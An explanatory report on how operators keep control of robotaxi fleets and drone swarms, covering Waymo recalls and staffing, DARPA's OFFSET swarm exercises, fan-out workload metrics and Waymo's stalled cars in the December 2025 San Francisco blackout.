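# Keeping operators in charge of self-driving fleets and drone swarms

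## What it means to be in charge of a fleet that drives or flies itself

A self-driving fleet is a group of vehicles that drive or fly themselves and that one organisation runs, usually through a central computer service. The most familiar kind is the robotaxi fleet, whose cars carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Delivery companies run similar fleets of drones, and armed forces are learning to send drones out in groups. People remain involved, mostly from a distance. Here, "operator" means a person who supervises, advises, commands or stops vehicles remotely, and "operating company" means the organisation that runs the fleet and is legally responsible for it.

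Some of the best public counts of these fleets come from recall filings. A company that recalls vehicles in the United States has to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, how many it is recalling. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported 3,067 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed in December, and 3,871 the following July in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). By November 2026 the number had reached 4,488, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), an increase of nearly half in under a year. Dimauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) reported a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027. The Chinese company Pony AI counted 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 in its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), and was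 aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year.

Employing one remote driver per car would save little money compared with running an ordinary taxi firm, so a few operators look after many cars. The operator ratio (vehicles in service for each operator on duty) therefore becomes a commercial decision as well as a safety one.

### What the vehicle does without help

The usual scale for self-driving cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that engineers call J3016. The scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Driverless robotaxis are at Level 4, which means that within stated conditions the system does all of the driving and handles its own failures. It must manage even if nobody takes over, whereas a Level 3 system may request that a person take over and need only keep driving for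 several seconds after the request, as SAE International (2016) explained in an earlier edition.

The stated conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the designers built the system. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, gives the examples of one feature for motorway traffic jams and another for a single neighbourhood in good weather. A Level 4 car can therefore drive itself very well in Phoenix but be unfit to do so in a snowstorm.

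When the car cannot go on, it should reach a minimal risk condition. *Express Terms* (2026), from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in that state, describes this as a "stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition concerns crashes and does not address what the stopped car blocks, so a robotaxi that stops across the doors of a fire station may well satisfy it. J3016 covers only road vehicles, but drones need an equivalent. It is harder for them to reach because hovering drains the battery, so a drone eventually has to land somewhere.

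### Four ways to be in charge

In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes over a data link. For example, if a hire car drives itself to the wrong side of a locked gate, an employee at a desk can back it out using a wheel, pedals and camera pictures. One person drives one vehicle and relies heavily on the link. If the picture arrives half a second late, a car travelling at 50 km/h has already moved about seven metres.

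Under continuous supervision, the machine drives while the operator watches throughout, ready to step in, like a driving instructor with a second brake pedal. *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026) classes this as a form of what engineers call "human on the loop", in which the machine acts without waiting for a person, but a person can still change what it does. With a human *in* the loop, the machine cannot proceed until someone decides.

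The vehicle usually initiates remote assistance. A robotaxi comes up behind a removal van parked across its lane, stops, and sends its camera pictures to an operator, who confirms that it may go round. The car then steers itself. Under California's definition, too, a remote assistant gives information or advice so that a trip can continue, but does not drive. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* presents the benefit largely as efficiency, since the company avoids the cost and delay of sending someone out to free a stuck car. When SAE added the terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving" to its standard, the interviewer in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) thought they seemed "a bit over the horizon". Five years later, California DMV's *Order to Adopt* added both jobs to the state's regulations.

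The last form is command by task, in which the operator gives a job to a whole group and the machines divide it up. For example, a farmer might outline a field on a tablet and have six drones divide the search for dry patches. In *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control*, Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen (2021) propose this kind of interface, with the operator "painting" an area on a map. They expect it to suit work that lasts hours or days. For short manoeuvres, they prefer that the operator pilot one leader drone while the others keep formation around it.

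In *Industry Led Use-Case Development for Human-Swarm Operations*, Clark, Naiseh and colleagues asked 11 professionals from defence and maritime organisations to write realistic missions, which give a fuller picture of command by task. In the combined scenario, a hurricane has trapped people under debris. One person assigns drones to blocks of airspace and watches their batteries and connections. A second, the analyst, checks what the drones report and decides where rescuers or ground vehicles should go. If communication fails, the drones fall back on behaviour that the operator chose beforehand, such as patrolling the last area assigned. Nobody flew this mission, but it describes what experienced people would want. They wanted two people, which suggests that looking after the drones and making sense of their findings are separate jobs. Researchers call the number of robots one person can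 handle fan-out, and they estimate it from how long each robot can be left alone and how long it needs attention.

### Fleets and swarms

Command by task matters most for swarms, which are groups of robots that coordinate partly among themselves and take orders as a group. In a centrally run fleet, each robotaxi coordinates with the company's service and hardly at all with the car beside it. Definitions of a swarm vary. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich include any three or more unmanned vehicles under one command with a shared mission, even when a central computer makes every decision. Clark and colleagues describe swarm robots as traditionally having no central control.

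The difference affects how well an operator can predict the result of an order. Saffre and colleagues describe two drones hovering 100 metres apart that are told to close to 50 metres, with a cruising speed of 10 metres per second. Each starts braking only when the gap reaches 50 metres, so they overshoot and keep swinging between 40 and 60 metres apart. Halving the permitted acceleration makes them take longer to brake, which widens the swing to between 30 and 70 metres. A better control rule would damp the swing, but even with only two drones, an operator who intuitively lowered the acceleration to calm them would have made it worse.

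Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich conclude that high-stakes missions should have central control, because a single decision point is easier to understand, audit and override. Their argument about oversight is persuasive. Their overall verdict is less so, because the abstract puts centralised designs ahead on every measure, while their own comparison rates them medium for fault tolerance and robust communication, where decentralised designs score high. These ratings are qualitative summaries of other studies, not measurements. A central service makes a fleet easier to command, but its failure can affect every vehicle at once. To reduce that risk, they propose backup command nodes and several communication paths.

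Machines in either arrangement can also learn from one another. The simplest way is fleet learning, which pools recordings from some cars to train software that all of them then run. In federated learning, the vehicles train on their own data and share only the resulting model updates, which a server combines. Machines can also learn by interacting, for instance in self-play, where an agent practises against copies of itself. Much of this learning can happen away from the road. Pony AI says it trains its driving software by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score) in simulated traffic, and that the resulting skills carry over between its taxis and its lorries. With any of these methods, both improvements and mistakes can reach thousands of vehicles at once.

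### Control as five powers

Being "in charge" needs a meaning that fits all these arrangements. The working definition here is this text's own and comes from no standard or statute. People control a fleet to the extent that they have the power

1. to see what the fleet is doing, including what it is about to do;
2. to intervene in time for the intervention to matter;
3. to stop the vehicles safely, in a place where stopping does no harm;
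4. to authorise or refuse an action before it happens;
5. to hold back new software, or withdraw software already in use.

These powers come in degrees, and an operator can have some without the others. A remote driver closely controls one car but may not know what the other 4,000 are doing. A swarm commander may be able to recall every drone in the air but not explain why one turned left. The person on shift can rarely decide to withdraw software; that usually falls to engineers and managers, sometimes under pressure from a regulator. The list also doesn't cover whether anyone uses these powers well. People debating armed drones use a stronger term for that, meaningful human control, which requires that people's reasons and responsibility, and not only their presence, govern what a system does.

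### Why keep operators at all?

A Level 4 car copes with its own failures but still needs someone in charge, most obviously because designers cannot list every situation in advance. Rivers describes a Waymo car that, in autumn 2026, came up behind police who were slowing a whole motorway with a rolling roadblock. The car tried to overtake them and went briefly onto the hard shoulder. A human driver would treat a line of police cars holding back traffic as an instruction, even without knowing a rule that covers it.

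The same episode shows why the size of a fleet matters. Waymo had already filed a recall in July because its cars might enter motorway construction zones at speed. According to NHTSA's report, this was sometimes because the system failed to recognise the zone. Eight more incidents in closed lanes followed between 1 October and 6 November, then three on 9 November alone. A bad human driver controls only one car, but every car here ran software with the same weakness. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, a single fault or event that disables or endangers many vehicles together. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records another from May, in which any of 3,791 cars might slow for a flooded lane on a faster road and then fail to stop.

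The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that California barred Waymo from motorways, and that the company then halted motorway trips across the country while it worked on a remedy. Waymo said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. Barring the cars from motorways ended the problem for the time being, without an operator having to catch each car. Somebody needed the authority to withdraw a capability from the whole fleet, which is a good reason to count that authority as part of control.

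Accountability is another reason to keep a person in charge, because a court or an accident inquiry needs someone who made the decision and can explain it. California has moved part of this burden to the operating company. Under rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, police can cite the company when one of its cars commits a moving violation. The citation does not establish who inside the company had the power to prevent the violation.

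Public authorities also give orders that a car has to obey. A police officer may wave traffic through a red light, or a fire crew may need the street empty. Under the same rules, companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and local officials can declare an area off limits electronically. The company then has two minutes to direct its vehicles out, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) recognises that an authority may even need to redirect cars outside their operational design domain, the conditions they are designed to drive in. Software can receive an order to leave an area, but for now a person is better at working out what a firefighter on the phone needs.

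### The trouble with people

Those time limits also show the main weakness of operators. A car at 50 km/h covers more than 400 metres in 30 seconds. An operator who responds in that time is soon enough to clear a street but too late to avoid a pedestrian, so the vehicle must act alone in the last second before a collision, even if an operator is formally in charge. It is also not obvious that human control would help. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If the company's figure is even roughly right, an operator who takes the wheel remotely may bring back the errors that automation removed.

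Attention is the deeper problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in *Ironies of Automation*, a short 1983 paper about industrial plants and flight decks. She observed that designers automate because they regard human operators as unreliable, but then leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. That leaves operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research on vigilance to argue that even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. People are even worse at taking over, which they must do when the job is hardest, because manual skill fades without practice and someone who has not been running the process has little feel for its present state. She concluded that the automated systems that fail least often may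 need the most spent on training their operators, which could cut into any savings on staff.

Forty years later, Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, took up the argument in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She found the old warnings still valid and added new ones. The more adaptive a system is, the harder it is for people to understand how it works and to spot its limits and biases. For a fleet, this is a problem every time the software changes, because what an operator has learned from experience about the cars' weaknesses may be out of date by the next shift.

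Saffre and colleagues point to research in which operators did better when automation acted on set criteria and let them veto its actions than when it waited for their consent each time. They also cite a study in which a well-designed display helped people solve swarm failures that no fixed procedure covered. These findings suggest that design matters a lot. But a veto helps only if the operator is paying attention, and Bainbridge doubted that operators would be.

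Remote assistance avoids some of this because the car requests help when it needs it, so nobody has to watch a screen constantly. But the operator sees only the trouble that the car has detected. If the car fails to recognise a construction zone, it won't request help. Constant real-time supervision, which Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich consider ideal for high-stakes missions, would let operators notice what the car misses, but it is subject to the half-hour limit. They also describe "anticipatory" supervision, in which people set limits before the machines start, such as no motorways, no flying past a certain line, and landing if the link drops. This requires no vigilance during the mission, but it protects only against dangers that somebody thought of beforehand.

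## The DARPA exercises with one commander and more than 100 robots

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a formula for fan-out, or how many robots one person can handle. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. The estimate is

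fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

which is the same as neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one.

If a robot can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the operator has time to serve five others while it works, so the fan-out is 10/2 + 1 = 6. If the operator also has to wait 3 minutes each time for the camera pictures to arrive, each interaction takes 5 minutes and the fan-out falls to 10/5 + 1 = 3. The slow data link halves the number of robots one operator can handle, even though the robots are just as capable as before.

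Published versions differ in what they count. Olsen and Goodrich prefer "interaction effort" to time, because most of the work is thinking, which is hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use activity time, or how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. Activity time can be longer than an operator would want to ignore the robot. A drone may be able to fly over a crowd for ten minutes without a new command, but a sensible operator would still monitor it.

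*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long the robot can work unattended and how long the operator thinks it can. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots one operator could manage. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and the more the operator misjudges that ability, the further fan-out falls below the limit. The formula also works only if the robots need help at different times. If they all need help at once, they have to queue, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

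### Calling plays

By this measure, a fan-out of 100 looks hopeless. If each robot needed 2 minutes of attention at a time, it would then have to operate without attention for 198 minutes. The kind of small drone that could be bought in such numbers had a battery life of 10 to 20 minutes.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, wanted swarms of that size anyway. Its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET) held field exercises in mock towns at military training sites, with harder missions each time. Two teams of contractors built swarms for it. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the last exercise of the team led by Raytheon BBN, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The robots were small wheeled rovers and multi-rotor drones that cost about $750 to $3,900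 each.

A single swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, and mostly assigned jobs to groups of robots. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares this to a quarterback in American football, who picks a play and may adjust it slightly before the players run it.

A typical play was to search the outside of a building. As Brown and Adams explain in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), this took four drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and a fifth with a downward-facing camera for the roof. The commander pointed at the building, and central software called the dispatcher picked the nearest free drones with suitable cameras. Each drone climbed to a randomly assigned height between 25 and 50 metres, planned its own route, flew to the building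 and came down to look. It flew home when it had finished or its battery ran low.

The fan-out formula still applies, but the commander now manages plays instead of robots. If a building search needs 2 minutes of attention and then runs for 10, one person can keep six searches going, which makes 30 drones at five per search. Bigger plays raise that number. The team also wrote mission plans beforehand, so the commander could start a whole phase of several plays with one signal. In one shift, the commander tried to assign close to 60 vehicles with one order.

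All this depends on the robots planning their own routes and spacing. A drone whose route was blocked hovered and looked for another. If it stayed stuck, the commander could "nudge" it, which made it climb a set distance and try again. Nudging one drone takes little work, but the work adds up when dozens are stuck at the same time.

### Measuring the commander's workload

Adams and colleagues collected data on 12 shifts. Eight took place in the mock town, and rain forced the other four into a hotel conference room, with only simulated robots. Two people took turns as commander. Both had been on the team since 2017, had helped develop the system, and used the interface for 3 to 8 hours a week.

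About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked the commander to rate cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical workload from 1 to 7. The commander also rated stress and fatigue. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone picked up speech, and a meter measured noise in the room. Software turned these recordings into a score for each kind of workload and combined them, with equal weight, into an overall estimate every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

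The commander could not wear an eye tracker with the headset, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from an existing model of one person supervising one large drone. This is a serious gap because they expected visual work to be one of the main demands of the job, and a fixed average cannot rise when the commander is searching a crowded display. The noise meter also kept failing, and some shifts had no speech data. Stress, however, probably raised the estimates, because it increases heart rate and breathing, which the software read as physical effort. The scores are a reasonable guide to when the job became harder, but I would not rely much on the exact threshold.

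Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range. At one estimate every five seconds, that is about 31 minutes in 17 hours. The paper reports 3.2%, apparently because the calculation left the overload estimates out of the total.

 

Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts. No estimate fell in the underload range, so the exercise did not test the boredom that Bainbridge described.

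### What overloaded the commanders

The busiest day was 16 November, when official visitors came to watch. The team put 91 physical vehicles in the launch area and planned to send them all out at once. The commander would normally have given blocked drones time to free themselves, but with visitors waiting, the commander started issuing extra orders within minutes. During the 35-minute visit, 16% of the estimates were in the overload range, compared with about 5% for the rest of the shift.

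The highest score that day came while the commander was trying to work out why drones were coming back. Some had finished their jobs. Simulated enemies and explosives had "neutralised" others, which then had to abandon their tasks until a person revived them over Bluetooth. A similar task caused the shift's longest spell of overload, which lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. The commander was counting the vehicles that were still active and those that needed new batteries.

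The longest spell of the exercise came the next day and lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, while almost nothing was flying. The mobile network linking the robots to the command centre kept failing, the team had restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was struggling to get orders through. The number of robots was evidently a poor guide to how hard the commander's job was.

Later in that shift, the team launched real drones in gusty wind and the display stopped updating. Drones of an older model began falling out of the sky almost immediately. The commander could not see the fleet or order the rest of that model home until the position data came back, about six minutes after launch, even though colleagues were asking for the drones' return.

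The other commander recalled that the team kept giving orders while position data was at least half a minute late, and said, "We were flying blind." This commander also felt overloaded in some shifts when the dispatcher could not be trusted to choose vehicles because it would assign real and simulated drones to the same job. The commander then had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could send a real drone up near the safety crew. Selecting robots one at a time brings back the limit that plays were meant to remove.

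### A second team and a crowded launch area

The other OFFSET team, led by Northrop Grumman, reported an even larger swarm. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes one user controlling 174 vehicles at the November 2021 exercise, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. This operator also chose tactics for groups, using gestures that worked on a laptop, a touchscreen or a headset.

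Raytheon's robots communicated through a base station. If buildings cut them off from it, two drones close together might be unable to exchange positions, which is a safety risk. Northrop Grumman's robots could pass messages directly to one another, which removes that problem but does not guarantee that the operator can reach them all.

With so many robots, both attention and space ran short, and DARPA had deliberately kept the launch area small. Brown and Adams report that satellite positioning could be wrong by up to 5 metres, so the Raytheon team kept its vehicles 5 metres apart on the ground. On a simple grid, its full fleet of 183 would need about 4,600 square metres, nearly two-thirds of a football pitch. Drones taking off also met others returning, and every blocked drone used battery while it waited.

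Olsen and Goodrich had warned that robots starting in one corner would get in each other's way, and that adding more would eventually stop helping, however good the interface. Brown and Adams cite earlier research in which a swarm's total performance rose with its size and then fell. A company that doubles its drones may therefore get less than twice the work out of them, and give its operators more blockages to deal with.

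### What the claim of 100 robots covers

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", and IEEE Spectrum reported that people can manage such a swarm "single-handedly". The exercise shows that one trained person can start and direct missions on this scale, but the headline is broader than the evidence supports.

On 16 November, the commander used 103 different vehicles during the shift, some of them simulated, but not all at the same time. On 17 November, more than 100 vehicles had tasks at the same time, but all of them were simulated, and simulated vehicles never got blocked. The Raytheon team's largest physical deployment was on 18 November, with 140 vehicles in the launch area and two commanders who divided the town between them. Oregon State University's figure of "up to 250" vehicles deployed at once must include simulated ones, since the team had only 183 physical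 vehicles at the final exercise.

The commander also had plenty of help. Safety spotters watched the robots in the field, while other people changed batteries, ran the dispatcher and walked through the launch area to revive drones. A colleague often told the commander which plan or play to use next. A company that advertised 100 drones per operator on this basis would be leaving out much of its staff.

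Two commanders are too few to show how an ordinary operator would perform, especially since both helped build the system. Unlike new staff, they knew its faults and could sometimes fix them during a mission.

Adams and colleagues measured how hard the commanders worked. They did not measure how many of the swarm's errors the commanders noticed or how quickly, which is the most important gap in the research. A commander with a comfortable workload could still overlook a drone searching the wrong building. Researchers could test this by planting faults in a mission and counting how many the commander caught.

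Recognition was also easier than it would be in a real town. Printed square tags represented people, bombs and clues, so the robots did not have to tell a civilian from a fighter. Adams and colleagues accept that less reliable recognition could add to the commander's work. "Securing" an enemy meant exchanging a Bluetooth signal, so the exercise did not test how well a person would authorise real force.

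### When the swarm changes size

During the exercises, the number of active robots kept changing as batteries ran down and hazards disabled vehicles. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues studied how such changes affect the person watching. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. Partway through each clip, one drone vanished. The participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

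The first experiment, with 16 people, used 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by at most two from one clip to the next. The second, with 18 people, used 8 to 24 drones and changed the number by 4 to 16. The researchers compared each result with results from clips that had the same number of drones but followed no change in number. This let them separate the effect of watching 12 drones, for example, from the effect of having just watched 14.

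After a small decrease, people tended to rate their workload at or above the baseline, as if some of the earlier effort lingered. After a small increase, their ratings were at or below it. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. With jumps of eight or more, the pattern in the workload ratings disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. An operator who suddenly takes over a colleague's drones may therefore miss more without feeling busier than usual, so self-reported workload would be a weak warning.

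The effects are modest, the groups were small, and the paper reports no significance tests. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change "resets" the operator, but that fits poorly with their prediction that bigger jumps would shift workload further from the baseline, since the shifts became smaller. The task was also far simpler than an OFFSET mission, because participants gave no orders and had no faults to resolve. The researchers point out that software could do most of this monitoring, leaving operators to assign tasks and handle new problems.

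### Giving orders in ordinary language

Newer systems try to shorten the interaction by letting operators say what they want. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company MSBAI that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. A language model translates the operator's request into a formal instruction but does not decide whether the action is safe. A separate rules engine checks each consequential action against fixed limits and can refuse it. The operator can still override the system.

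This could solve a problem that Olsen and Goodrich identified. They imagined a robot that could work alone for a long time but needed its orders in formal logic, so writing the orders used up the time saved. Speaking is much quicker, but the operator then has to check that the software interpreted the order correctly. If someone asks for a search of the north building and the model selects the one next to it, the order may not break any safety rule. The rules engine would then allow it, and the operator would have to spot the mistake.

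## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Waymo's operators mostly answer requests from the cars, whereas in the DARPA exercises a commander gave orders that the robots carried out. The requests are usually spread out, but on 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, and cars all over the affected area needed help with the same problem within a few hours.

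### How a Waymo car gets help

Much of the public information about this work comes from an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey, who sent questions about remote operators to seven companies on 3 February 2026. All seven replied, including Tesla, Waymo and Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries.

When a Waymo car requests a path around an obstacle, the company's system sends the request to an available operator certified for that type of problem. The car checks the operator's suggested path against what its sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. In an example from Waymo's letter, a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The operator returns to a general pool, and the next request may come from a car in another city.

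Waymo said its operators answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an operator replies. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean.

The car can reject an operator's advice, which protects passengers when the operator has outdated information or makes a mistake. This protection is incomplete, since federal investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a stopped school bus after an operator gave it wrong information. The car can also reject correct advice, so an operator can't force it to move even when it should.

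### Seventy operators and 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 operators on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per operator. The total workforce must be considerably larger, since the 70 are only those on shift.

About half of them work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. The total includes a separate US-based event response team that handles collisions, talks to police and arranges towing, so fewer than 70 people are free for routine requests. But some of the 3,000 cars are always charging or parked. If Waymo had kept the same staffing until November, when its fleet reached 4,488, the ratio would have risen to 64 cars per person. The company expects staffing to follow the number of requests instead, and said that requests per mile had fallen.

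The ratio of cars to operators means little without knowing how often the cars request help. If 43 cars each need 30 seconds of help once a day, their operator is idle nearly all the time. If each needs it every ten minutes, the operator has more than two hours of work every hour. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies had refused to disclose how often their operators step in. Motional, another robotaxi developer, came closest, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026, but without the totals nobody can tell how much work that saved.

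Markey's office gave more attention to the Philippine operators, whom Waymo had acknowledged at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in February. They hold local driving licences, and their lack of American ones is a reasonable concern. Data typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel one way between them and a car, compared with 150 for operators in the United States. The extra tenth of a second matters much less for advising a car that has already stopped than it would for steering remotely. Markey later asked NHTSA to investigate remote operations across the industry, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

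Tesla's operators have more direct control than Waymo's. As a last resort, they can take over a car moving at no more than 2 mph (3 km/h) and drive it remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). This could clear a junction without a recovery crew, but in a blackout there may be no operator free to drive a single car, and the data link may not be good enough. Waymo's nearest equivalent is a tool that prompts a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February, the company had used it only in training.

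Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026), but have since loosened the rule. The ratios alone don't show that Waymo's cars need a fourteenth as much help, because a person who watches three cars continuously has a different job from one who answers requests from a pool.

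### What happened on 20 December

At 2:18 pm, firefighters received a call to a burning electricity substation, and they arrived two minutes later. A Waymo car was blocking traffic there, and they had to move it to make room for more fire engines. LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* puts the start of the blackout at 2:30 pm. If both times are right, the car was probably blocking traffic before the blackout began, so a backlog of requests from the blackout can't explain the obstruction.

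The power cut affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in the city, Fortune reported. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes asked an operator to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explained that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than the operators could handle them. Cars waited at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and one resident told Fortune that five had crowded the junction outside his flat.

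In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, Waymo counted 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area. The commission defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. There was roughly one stoppage for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some may have happened away from those signals. Waymo had described its confirmation requests as occasional, but on this evidence long waits were common.

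KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transport authority, SFCTA, both reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. They appear to have counted each long stop as a separate car, since only 829 Waymo cars were operating in the outage area between noon and 11 pm. That is an average of nearly two long stops per car.

In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two, but the city's records contain at least four cases of first responders moving a car.

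### The effect on emergency crews

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) is the fullest public account of the disruption. SFMTA filed it with the commission on behalf of itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

An ambulance set out at 5:14 pm and encountered a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and asked the company to move the car. They called again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late.

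At 5:32 pm, as firefighters headed to another fire, the city sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area. A Waymo car still blocked a street that one of the crews needed. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on them, mostly waiting. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo himself.

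Waymo told the city's hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its answers to these calls on the hotline. The calls should have let emergency crews bypass the backlog, because a firefighter standing next to a blocked fire engine knows which car most urgently needs to move, even if hundreds of others sent their requests earlier.

Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm, nearly three and a half hours after the blackout began. SFMTA found that most reports of trouble came later, between 6 pm and 8 pm. Some people may have reported a car long after it stopped, but cars were also still on the street after the suspension. They had to find somewhere to park or cross dark junctions to reach a depot, and Waymo brought them back in waves.

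The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. SFMTA believes the true numbers were higher because staff were too busy to report everything. It also says it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. The emergency number received about 40% more calls than usual that day, and most had nothing to do with robotaxis.

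### How 70 operators can fall behind

Waymo keeps its request rates confidential, so the rates in this example are invented. If each request takes an operator 30 seconds, 70 operators can answer 8,400 requests an hour. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, they use 36% of that capacity, and most get an answer almost immediately.

Now suppose the traffic lights fail in a city with 800 of those cars, and each car there starts sending ten requests an hour. Together they send 8,000 an hour, while the 2,200 cars elsewhere still send 2,200. The total of 10,200 an hour exceeds capacity by 1,800. After ten minutes, up to 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about two minutes.

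In practice, the queue would not keep growing at that rate, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send another request. At ten requests per hour of driving, a car in the blackout drives for 6 minutes on average and then waits *W* minutes for an answer, so it sends one request every 6 + *W* minutes. A car elsewhere sends one every 60 + *W* minutes. The queue stops growing when requests arrive only as fast as the operators can answer them, which is 140 a minute:

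800/(6 + *W*) + 2,200/(60 + *W*) = 140

This gives a wait of about 1.7 minutes, including the 30 seconds the operator spends on the request. At any moment, about 170 of the 800 cars in the city are stopped.

But operators may take longer to judge a dark junction full of stopped cars. If each request takes 60 seconds instead of 30, they can answer only 70 a minute, and the wait rises about eightfold to 14 minutes. The table compares some ways to shorten the wait.

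| Change, with 60 seconds per request | Wait for an answer | Cars waiting in the city |
|---|---:|---:|
| No change | 14 minutes | 560 of 800 |
| Cars in the city send half as many requests | 9 minutes | 340 of 800 |
| Half of the city's cars leave the road | 5 minutes | 180 of 400 |
| 140 operators instead of 70 | 1.7 minutes | 170 of 800 |

These are averages, and the invented rates are harsher than those of the real blackout. With no change, the city's cars would in 40 minutes make as many stops of over two minutes as Waymo recorded in the whole outage. But the example shows why an operator ratio that is comfortable on a normal day is poor evidence of what will happen in an emergency. It also shows how trouble can spread between cities, since with a single first-come, first-served queue, about 410 cars elsewhere would be waiting even though the traffic lights there worked.

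Waymo says that if one of its four operations centres fails, the others can take over its work. That protects the service against a fire at the Arizona centre, but a surge in requests uses up the capacity of all four at once.

### Who or what failed

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said the company should have suspended service as soon as the problems began. The example above supports his advice, since taking half the city's cars off the road cuts the wait by nearly two-thirds. Suspending service works best early, while the cars can still reach a parking place without much help.

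Waymo's explanation largely agrees with his. The company said it was changing its confirmation checks to suit the current size of its fleet, which implies that it had let the fleet outgrow them. However, the checks are part of the software, so both software and management contributed to the failure. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but were still programmed to ask for confirmation, and the company had too few people available to respond.

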